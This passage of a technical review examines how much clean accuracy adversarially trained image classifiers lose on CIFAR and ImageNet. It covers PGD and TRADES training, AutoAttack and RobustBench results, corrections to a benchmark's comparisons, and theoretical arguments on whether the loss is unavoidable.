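# The clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training and the attempts to reduce it

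## What adversarial training does and how its accuracy cost is defined

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Researchers adopted it because it largely withstood stronger attacks, while most rival defences failed. However, an adversarially trained network usually classifies fewer unaltered images correctly than the same network after standard training, which uses only unaltered images. How large this drop in accuracy looks, and whether a given method seems to reduce it, depends a good deal on how it is measured.

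A classifier gives an image one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. *SORA* (2026), following Szegedy and colleagues (2014), defines an adversarial example as a test image plus a perturbation too faint to notice but computed to change the predicted class. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a more precise definition. For an image x that the classifier gets right, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an adversarial example is another valid image within a distance ε of x that the classifier puts in a wrong class. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Researchers mostly measure the distance with either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. They keep the budget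 small enough that the image still shows the same thing, so that a change in the predicted class is a classification error.

### The two objectives

Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make a loss L small. The loss is high when the network gives little probability to the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the now standard form of adversarial training, which differs from standard training by one operation:

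$$\text{standard:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\, L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The second line is the min-max objective. An adversary picks the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

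The second line has no separate term for the unaltered image, but the adversary can choose δ = 0, so the loss on the unaltered image can never exceed the worst-case loss. A network that could push the worst-case loss close to zero would therefore also have high clean accuracy. On hard datasets, networks don't achieve this, and theorists have constructed data on which accuracy and robustness conflict for any classifier.

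### One training step in numbers

Finding the exact worst perturbation is computationally infeasible, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent or PGD. In the notation of Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, it starts from a random δ inside the budget and repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

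They use ten steps with α = 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. For example, the adversary can move a red value of 100 anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start lands on 103 and the gradient stays positive, meaning that a higher value would raise the loss, the value rises to 105 and then 107. Each step is exactly 2 because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. The next step would reach 109, which is outside the budget, so the projection sets the value back to 108. If the sign later flips, the value drops to 106. Values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a value of 252 can rise only to 255.

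Each step moves all the values in the image at once in this way, and takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ten steps of 2 levels can move a value by 20 levels, more than the 16 between the two ends of the allowed range, so the search can cross the whole range from any starting point.

The weights stay fixed while the perturbation is computed. Training then updates them to lower the loss on the final perturbed image with its original label, just as standard training does with an unaltered image. Mądry and colleagues justify this update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that a gradient step computed at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for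 High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the same ten steps, step size and budget on small images, but only two steps on ImageNet to save computation.

### Datasets, budgets and the standard test

Three datasets carry most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Image size (pixels) | Classes | Usual budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | ℓ∞ 8/255; ℓ2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
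| ImageNet | varies by model, commonly 224 × 224 | 1,000 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Its two perturbation budgets differ in severity. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting every one by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times what the ℓ2 budget allows. However, the ℓ2 adversary can concentrate its whole perturbation on a few pixels.

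Clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly whatever the adversary does within the budget. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), so researchers usually run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, since a model can look robust because the attack was weak, and the result is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, with PGD on CIFAR-10 and got 85.35% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 48.35% under ten steps of PGD, 46.31% under fifty, and 44.33% under AutoAttack.

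AutoAttack is the usual choice. Croce and Hein built it because plain PGD fails in predictable ways. One is its fixed step size. Another is subtler: multiply all of a network's scores by a large constant and its decisions stay the same, but the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD no longer has a direction to follow. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

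- a version of PGD that sets its own step size, on the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and only queries the network.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had claimed in all but two cases. For 13 models, it was lower by more than 10%.

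RobustBench is the public leaderboard built around this test. For each model it lists clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy, architecture and any use of extra training data. Its maintainers exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these designs often defeat standard attacks without making the model more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard across the four combinations of dataset and budget in the table, the newest from 2024.

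### The gap and the matched pair

The clean-accuracy gap is the clean accuracy of a standard model minus that of an adversarially trained one, in percentage points. Bunzel computes the same difference with the opposite sign. The gap depends heavily on which standard model is used, which the definition does not specify.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a WRN-28-10 (a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width multiplier of 10) on CIFAR-10 once with standard training and once with adversarial training, using the same schedule and settings. Standard training gave 95.37% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, while adversarial training gave 86.40% and 45.09%. The clean-accuracy gap is 8.97 points, roughly the loss that Mądry and colleagues found in 2017. The gap grows to 13.10 points if the robust model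 is compared with the best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's records, at 99.50%, but the additional four points come from using a better standard model for comparison.

Hou and Liu's two networks have the same architecture, data and training recipe, and differ only in whether training included an adversary. Such matched pairs are surprisingly scarce. Bunzel looked for a standard model of the same architecture for each of the 186 RobustBench entries, but found a direct match for only 90 and used a related architecture for 94 others. Even for the direct matches, the standard model's accuracy comes from model collections and original architecture papers, so its training recipe may differ from the robust model's.

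### Trading one accuracy for the other

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two parts. Some images the model gets wrong even when nobody touches them. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the border between classes that the adversary can push them across. Their loss, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the notation of Gowal and colleagues:

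$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far the adversary can move the predicted probabilities f(x), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It makes no use of the label. The weight β controls how much the training cares about stable predictions relative to correct ones, and at β = 0 only standard training remains. Zhang and colleagues, who write β as 1/λ, varied it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and tested with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255:

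| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As β rises, robust accuracy increases less for each point of clean accuracy lost. The gain is about 4.2 points per point lost between β = 0.1 and β = 1, and about 1.1 between β = 1 and β = 5 (calculated).

Lowering β can shrink the clean-accuracy gap while leaving a model with little robustness, as Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 results show. Their standard ResNet-18 had 95.09% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. PGD training gave 84.07% clean and 43.10% robust accuracy, while TRADES with a low β gave 91.49% clean and only 3.31% robust accuracy. The clean-accuracy gaps, calculated here from those figures, are 11.02 points for PGD training and 3.60 for TRADES. Reporting only the gaps would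 suggest that TRADES had removed two thirds of the cost. This is why Bunzel does not combine the two accuracies into a single score.

Such results are better shown on a plot with clean accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other, where each model is a point. The rows of the table above trace a curve on this plot. The frontier is the outer edge of the points, made up of the models that no other model in the comparison beats on both accuracies. Changing β moves a model along the frontier, and changing the budget used in training has roughly the same effect. A method shifts the frontier outward if it raises one accuracy without lowering the other.

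Real cases are often less clear. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares its own method, RPAT++, with an earlier one, ReBAT, on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18. At their best checkpoints, ReBAT has 82.09% clean and 50.72% AutoAttack accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget, and RPAT++ has 82.63% and 51.00%. RPAT++ is higher on both, so this is an outward shift, but a tiny one. When Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 ten times with identical settings, robust accuracy varied by ±0.23 points around 50.80% and clean accuracy by ±1.20 points around 84.85%. Training ReBAT against a stronger adversary is a poor trade rather than an outward shift, because it lowers clean accuracy by 4.52 points, to 77.57%, and raises AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.19 points, to 50.91%.

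Whether a method appears to improve the trade-off also depends on the baseline. On RobustBench, a model may have a better combination of clean and robust accuracy only because it is larger or was trained on more data. Pan and Yao therefore held the network and the data fixed across more than twenty methods. One of them, GAT, which takes little compute, reached 85.10% clean and 49.15% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Compared with plain PGD training (85.35% and 44.33%), that looks like a large outward shift of the frontier. Compared with PGD training that also averages the network's weights over the course of training (82.36% and 50.49%), GAT gains 2.74 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.34 points of robust accuracy, which is a move along the frontier.

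## The size of the drop on CIFAR and ImageNet since 2017

### The first measurements

The earliest studies of adversarial training, by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 and Miyato and colleagues in 2016, found that it improved accuracy on ordinary test data. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and found a small loss. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6% with Inception v3, a convolutional network, and from 78.7% to 78.1% with a slightly deeper version.

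Their adversary was weak, however. It took a single gradient step towards the class the network considered least likely. Only 16 of the 32 images in each batch were adversarial, and each counted 0.3 times as much as a clean image, so they carried about 23% of the weight in the loss (calculated). The resulting network looked robust to the attack it had trained on, classifying 74.0% of the attacked images correctly at a budget of 4/255, against 27.2% for the standard network.

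An iterative version of the same attack removed almost all of this gain, leaving the adversarially trained network with 7.5% accuracy and the standard one with 5.5%. Under a different iterative attack, which pushes the image away from its true class, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the standard one, at 25.2% against 28.1%. By the present standard of robustness, the network lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy and gained almost nothing. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative examples, but got no robustness from it and could not prevent a significant drop in clean accuracy.

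One possible explanation for the accuracy gains in earlier papers is that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, making the training data harder to fit. This helps on a small dataset, where the main problem is overfitting. On ImageNet, where networks of the time still made many errors on the training images themselves, it does more harm than good.

Mądry and colleagues trained against a stronger adversary in 2017 and lost much more clean accuracy. They trained a widened ResNet on CIFAR-10 using only adversarial images, generated with seven PGD steps at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a drop of 7.9 points. The adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. When they trained with a one-step attack at the same budget instead, the networks learned to recognise the attack's narrow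 set of perturbations. These networks had no robustness to PGD and also did poorly on clean images, so training against a weak adversary does not guarantee a small loss of clean accuracy.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.8%. The network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest PGD attack, even though the adversary could change each pixel by 0.3 of the full brightness range. Digits are easy enough that one network can fit both the clean and the perturbed images, which it could not do on CIFAR-10.

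Later testing supports the CIFAR-10 result. RobustBench lists the model of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is less than two points below the robust accuracy they first reported.

### How the choice of standard model changes the gap

Bunzel calculated the gap for all 186 models in VanillaBench against five standard-model references. Three come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results: the best model on each dataset, the median model, and the median of the top ten. The fourth is the best model published by the end of the robust model's own year, and the fifth is a standard model with the same or a related architecture. The table gives the mean gap for each reference.

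| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy (%) | 87.49 | 91.79 | 66.61 | 73.12 |
| Mean AutoAttack accuracy (%) | 53.44 | 76.36 | 32.12 | 46.69 |
| **Mean gap, in points, to:** | | | | |
| Best standard model | 12.01 | 7.71 | 29.47 | 17.88 |
| Best as of the same year | 11.92 | 7.70 | 29.40 | 17.76 |
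| Median of the top ten | 11.79 | 7.50 | 27.19 | 16.73 |
| Median standard model | 11.41 | 7.11 | 24.34 | 9.48 |
| Same or related architecture | 7.59 | 3.50 | 17.47 | 8.52 |
| Same architecture only | 7.92 | 4.04 | 13.96 | 8.52 |

Using the median standard model as the reference instead of the best one nearly halves the gap on ImageNet. The Papers with Code list for ImageNet has 105 entries, ranging from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest are models that learned from one or a few examples per class. On CIFAR-10, using the median changes the gap by only 0.6 points, because the list has about twenty models and their median accuracy is 98.90%. Matching robust and standard models by year makes almost no difference on any of the datasets. The best CIFAR models date from 2019 and 2020, so nearly every robust model is compared with the same reference.

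The most robust models have smaller gaps than the average in all four columns. For the ten models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each column, Bunzel reports a mean gap to the best standard model of 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 5.70 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 13.06 on ImageNet and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. The smallest CIFAR-10 gap is 4.27 points. Bunzel credits it to MixedNUTS, which combines a standard and a robust network, but by RobustBench's figures it belongs to a similar combination called adaptive smoothing (95.23% clean, 68.06% AutoAttack), and MixedNUTS has a slightly larger gap.

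The first four references measure how far robust models are from the state of the art, which matters when choosing between a robust model and the best one available. Only the last two rows of the table are relevant to how much accuracy is lost because of the training method itself, and they also have problems.

### Errors in the matched comparison

The worst problem is in the CIFAR-100 column, where Bunzel apparently used a CIFAR-10 accuracy as the reference. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for WRN-70-16, a very large Wide ResNet, and substituted the smaller WRN-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel also lists a CIFAR-100 model with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points below its substitute, which implies the same 95.34% reference. A WRN-40-8 cannot plausibly reach that on CIFAR-100, where Bunzel's figure for WRN-28-10 is 80.75%.

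The largest matched gap on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, has the same source. RobustBench lists a WRN-70-16 with 60.86% clean and 30.03% AutoAttack accuracy, and that clean accuracy is 34.48 points below 95.34%. Six CIFAR-100 entries are plain WRN-70-16s or MeanSparse versions of them. If their reference is 80.75% instead, the mean gap falls from 17.47 to about 15.2 points. Three more entries combine a WRN-70-16 with other networks, and correcting those as well would bring the mean to about 14.0 (both revised means are calculated). That is almost the same as the 13.96 points Bunzel reports for same-architecture matches, a figure based on only ten models.

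On CIFAR-10 the same stand-in instead makes the gap for WRN-70-16 too small. This much larger network gets a lower reference than WRN-28-10, a network of the same family that Bunzel lists at 96.00%. That explains why, under the ℓ2 budget, a WRN-70-16 with 95.51% clean and 87.28% AutoAttack accuracy appears to beat its standard counterpart by 0.17 points. Against 96.00% it would be 0.49 points behind. No robust model is ahead in any of the same-architecture matches under this budget.

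Even when the architectures match exactly, the standard model's accuracy depends on its training recipe. Standard accuracies for WRN-28-10 or a close equivalent include 94.78% on RobustBench, 95.2% in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, 95.37% in those of Hou and Liu, and 96.00% in VanillaBench. The difference is larger for ResNet-18, since Bunzel uses 93.02% and Hou and Liu reached 95.09%. An uncertainty of one or two points is tolerable when the gap is eight points, but serious for the best recent models, whose gaps are only a few points.

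For ImageNet, Bunzel counts all 30 matches as exact, but some pair a robust model that has a modified input layer with the unmodified network. For references from torchvision, a standard library of trained models, Bunzel used the weights from the original training recipe rather than the improved ones. A better-trained reference would widen the gap.

Bunzel's comparison is also mismatched in training data. About a quarter of the robust models on the two CIFAR ℓ∞ lists used extra data (26.5% on CIFAR-10 and 23.7% on CIFAR-100), while the standard networks trained only on the original images. The true share is higher because RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data. More than twenty of its CIFAR-10 entries are marked "no" for extra data although they trained on between one million and 300 million generated images. A standard network given the same images might also improve, in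 which case the matched gaps for these models are too small.

Bunzel tried to handle this with a second set of references, limited to standard models without extra data. It doesn't help much, since on every dataset the best model in that set has the same accuracy as the best model overall. The 91.0% on ImageNet comes from CoCa, an image-text foundation model trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. Bunzel concedes that the website's label for extra data is imperfect.

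Several figure captions in VanillaBench also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. Another gives a range of 79% to 95% for clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the mean is 66.61%. The captions may describe an earlier version of the data, and the tables are the safer source. Averaging the 98 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench gives the same clean accuracy (87.49%) and AutoAttack accuracy (53.44%) as the tables.

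Those 98 entries, though, include a small network built so that its robustness can be proved mathematically. It has 44.73% clean and 32.64% AutoAttack accuracy, and the largest gap in VanillaBench, 54.77 points. Four others have between 0.00% and 1.35% AutoAttack accuracy, so they lost some clean accuracy but gained almost no robustness. One of these, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean and 1.35% AutoAttack accuracy, is consistent with the smallest same-architecture gap on CIFAR-10, 2.18 points. Removing all five raises the average only from 87.49% to 87.79% (calculated).

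After these corrections, the main finding still holds: no model on the four lists reaches the clean accuracy of the best standard model. The average matched gap on CIFAR-10, just under 8 points, is also credible, since it agrees with the 7.9 points of Mądry and colleagues and is close to Hou and Liu's 8.97. The drop is clearly larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, but the CIFAR-100 gap is about 14 points rather than 17.5, a little under twice the CIFAR-10 gap. The ImageNet figure of 8.5 points is a usable rough average over very different networks. In two cases a robust model appears to beat a standard model of the same architecture, but the differences are too small, and the references too uncertain, to count as evidence that the drop can vanish.

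### CIFAR-10 year by year

Bunzel also reports the robust models' mean clean accuracy by year of publication, but not their robust accuracy. The table adds the yearly mean robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ budget, calculated from the entries on RobustBench.

| Year | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean AutoAttack accuracy (%, calculated) | Best standard model so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
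| 2018 | 1 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 93.57 |
| 2019 | 18 | 86.99 | 42.17 | 99.37 |
| 2020 | 25 | 84.56 | 45.01 | 99.50 |
| 2021 | 23 | 88.39 | 59.66 | 99.50 |
| 2022 | 17 | 87.50 | 58.42 | 99.50 |
| 2023 | 4 | 93.16 | 68.24 | 99.50 |
| 2024 | 10 | 91.42 | 67.10 | 99.50 |

Between the first and last rows, clean accuracy rose by about four points and robust accuracy by 23, so the gap narrowed without a loss of robustness.

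The overall trend is more reliable than the figures for individual years. The 2018 row contains only one model, by Mądry and colleagues, dated by the year of its conference. Its gap to the best standard model is only 6.43 points because the best 2018 entry in the Papers with Code list is less accurate than the standard network Mądry and colleagues had already trained. The dip in 2020 comes largely from the one provably robust network, without which the mean would be 86.22% (calculated).

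The jump in 2023 is based on four models, all trained on at least ten million generated images. Differences in the use of generated images also explain the decline in 2024. Three of that year's ten models are not listed as using them, and their clean accuracies are between 85.31% and 86.54%. The other seven average 93.74% (calculated).

We can therefore compare two models with the same network and training data. The model of Mądry and colleagues is listed as a WRN-34-10 with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% AutoAttack accuracy. A 2022 entry, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, uses the same network, also without extra or generated images, and reaches 88.71% and 57.81%. Robust accuracy rose by 13.77 points, but clean accuracy rose by only 1.57. So when researchers had only the original 50,000 images, nearly all the progress was in robustness, and the clean-accuracy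 gap stayed much as it was in 2017.

Adding generated images to the training data shrinks the gap. A WRN-28-10 from 2023, adversarially trained with 20 million generated images, has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% AutoAttack accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 2.34 points lower than that of RobustBench's standard WRN-28-10 and 3.56 points lower than Bunzel's reference for the same network. Neither standard network was trained on the generated images.

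### The top of the leaderboard

Bunzel names a MeanSparse model as the most robust in all four columns. MeanSparse is applied after adversarial training and alters the network's features, the intermediate values it computes from an image. It sets features that are close to their average value to that average and leaves larger deviations unchanged. The idea is that small deviations contribute little to recognising the image but help the adversary considerably. If this were right, MeanSparse would raise robust accuracy while barely reducing clean accuracy.

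AutoAttack seemed to confirm it. But a feature fixed at its average no longer responds to small changes in the image, so the gradient through it is zero and a gradient-based attack gets no guidance. A known method for getting around this, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), runs the real network forwards but replaces the flat operation with a smooth one when computing gradients. RobustBench now lists the results of this stronger attack next to the AutoAttack figures, including on its CIFAR-100 list.

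| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Accuracy under the strongest known attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| the same with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, modified WRN-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| the same with MeanSparse | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| the same with MeanSparse | 75.13 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

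MeanSparse's apparent gain came from a weakness in the test. In all three pairs, the version with MeanSparse now has slightly lower clean and robust accuracy than the network it started from.

The leading CIFAR-10 model is therefore the plain WRN-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on 300 million generated images. The leading CIFAR-100 model is the WRN-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained on 50 million. In April 2026 neither list had an entry from 2025 or 2026. This downward revision is the only recent change at the top, and it does not change the clean-accuracy gaps.

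### ImageNet

Robust ImageNet models after Kurakin and colleagues' work started from a much lower clean accuracy. In Bunzel's figures, the 2019 entries average 62.56% and the 2020 entries 60.25%. Most of these early models were ResNet-50s, which reach about 76% after standard training with torchvision's original recipe. Adversarial training at 4/255 therefore lowered the clean accuracy of the 2019 entries by roughly 13 to 14 points, whereas training on the one-step attacks of 2016 had lowered it by less than one point. The largest matched gap on the ImageNet list is 20.51 points.

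The mean then rose to 72.64% in 2022, 75.88% in 2023 and 77.35% in 2024. Part of this rise came from researchers moving from ResNets to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and to ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks redesigned along similar lines. These networks are also more accurate after standard training, and the median matched reference on the ImageNet list is 83.12%. The same-architecture gap has therefore shrunk by less than the 17-point rise in clean accuracy since 2020.

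Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared the two families directly and found that small design choices matter a lot for robustness, most of all the first layer. Transformers and ConvNeXts normally begin by cutting the image into separate patches and processing each in one step. Replacing this with a ConvStem, a short stack of ordinary convolutions, made the models more robust, and so did changing the training scheme.

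It is harder to establish how much clean accuracy Singh and colleagues' models lose. Bunzel reports that their ConvNeXt-B has the smallest ImageNet gap, 1.02 points below the median standard model without extra data, which implies a clean accuracy of 81.48%. A standard ConvNeXt-B scores about 84%, so the matched gap would be under 3 points, against an average of 8.52. The model's clean accuracy would also be well above the 2023 mean. On both CIFAR lists, the substantially robust model with the highest clean accuracy combines a standard and a robust network, and Bunzel named the wrong model on CIFAR-10. The 81.48% may also come from a combined model rather than Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, so it is not reliable evidence that a new first layer nearly closes the gap.

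The top ImageNet entry in VanillaBench is a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a large transformer, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% AutoAttack accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 12.20 points below that of the best standard model. Swin-L's reported accuracy with standard training and additional pretraining images is about 86%, so the gap to the same architecture is closer to 7 or 8 points, roughly half the loss of the 2019 models. The 62.12% may be too high, because AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of MeanSparse on both CIFAR datasets, but the clean accuracy is not in doubt.

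VanillaBench also omits a much more robust model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) reports adversarially training ViT-g, a very large vision transformer, on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion images. The model beat the previous ℓ∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points under AutoAttack. The leaderboard record before MeanSparse was 59.56%, which would put the new model at about 71% (calculated). Any account of the best ImageNet results based on RobustBench alone is therefore out of date, at least for robust accuracy.

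## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

No model on the four RobustBench lists matches the best standard classifiers on clean images, but this doesn't prove that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Four main explanations attribute the lower accuracy to the images themselves, the limits of current training methods, mislabelled and unusual training images, or the loss function. They differ on how far larger networks and more data can reduce the gap.

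### A dataset where accuracy and robustness conflict

The case for an unavoidable loss starts from a small constructed example. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, define a task with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

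The strong feature gives the right class with probability p, say 95%. A weak feature is a noisy number whose mean is slightly above zero (η) for one class and slightly below (−η) for the other. A single weak feature is almost useless, but a classifier can average many of them. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average for class +1 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

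An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, cannot flip the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, but it can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. The average for class +1 then has a mean of −0.03, and the averaging classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier on this data faces a version of the same problem. Let a be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong, both averaged over the two classes. Its clean error is then

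$$\delta = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The adversary's shift gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. An attacked input with a right strong feature therefore looks just like a clean input from the opposite class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier gets the attacked input right only when it would get that clean input wrong, which happens at rate b. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs with a wrong strong feature right at rate a. Since p is at least one half,

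$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; p\,b + (1-p)\,a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\,b + p\,a\big] \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1−p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% for both clean and robust accuracy. Above 95%, each extra percentage point of clean accuracy lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

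The bound holds for a network of any size, and even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. If real images behave like this, neither more data nor larger models will remove the loss. Tsipras and colleagues found results consistent with this in real images. When they trained on small subsets of a dataset, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit faded as they added images, and on the full datasets the adversarially trained networks did worse than the standard ones. However, these experiments only cover data up to the size of the existing training sets, and the theorem doesn't establish whether photographs contain anything like the weak features.

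### Fragile features in real images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that image datasets do contain similar fragile features. A feature here is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an adversary perturbs each image to make y·f(x) as small as possible. The fragile features are those that are useful but not robustly useful.

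Ilyas and colleagues tested whether standard networks rely on such features by building a training set that looks completely mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class, added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign the image to that class, and labelled it as that class. A picture might still look like a dog but have the label "cat" and a faint pattern that the network associates with cats. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

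The new network reached 63.3% clean accuracy when the target classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a second version, all images in a class got the same wrong label, and accuracy was 43.7%. The lower figure is more convincing because the visible content of every training image was now paired with a wrong label, so a network that relied on that content would have done worse than guessing.

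Standard networks get predictive value from fragile features, which are patterns that a small perturbation can overwrite. Adversarial training stops the network from using them, so clean accuracy loses whatever only those features contributed. But robust features may be able to provide most of what fragile features contribute. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset that has such fragile features, yet adversarial training on it finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier. Their experiment shows that networks use fragile features, but it doesn't show that high accuracy requires them.

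### The distance between classes

In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, a small perturbation can turn a typical member of one class into a plausible member of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real classes are that close together. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image of a different class. If the smallest of these distances exceeds 2ε, the adversary can't turn two images of different classes into the same image.

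| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. The figures for Restricted ImageNet and SVHN leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

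With this much separation, a classifier that is accurate and robust on all these images must exist, and Yang and colleagues write one down. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes. For each class i, the classifier computes

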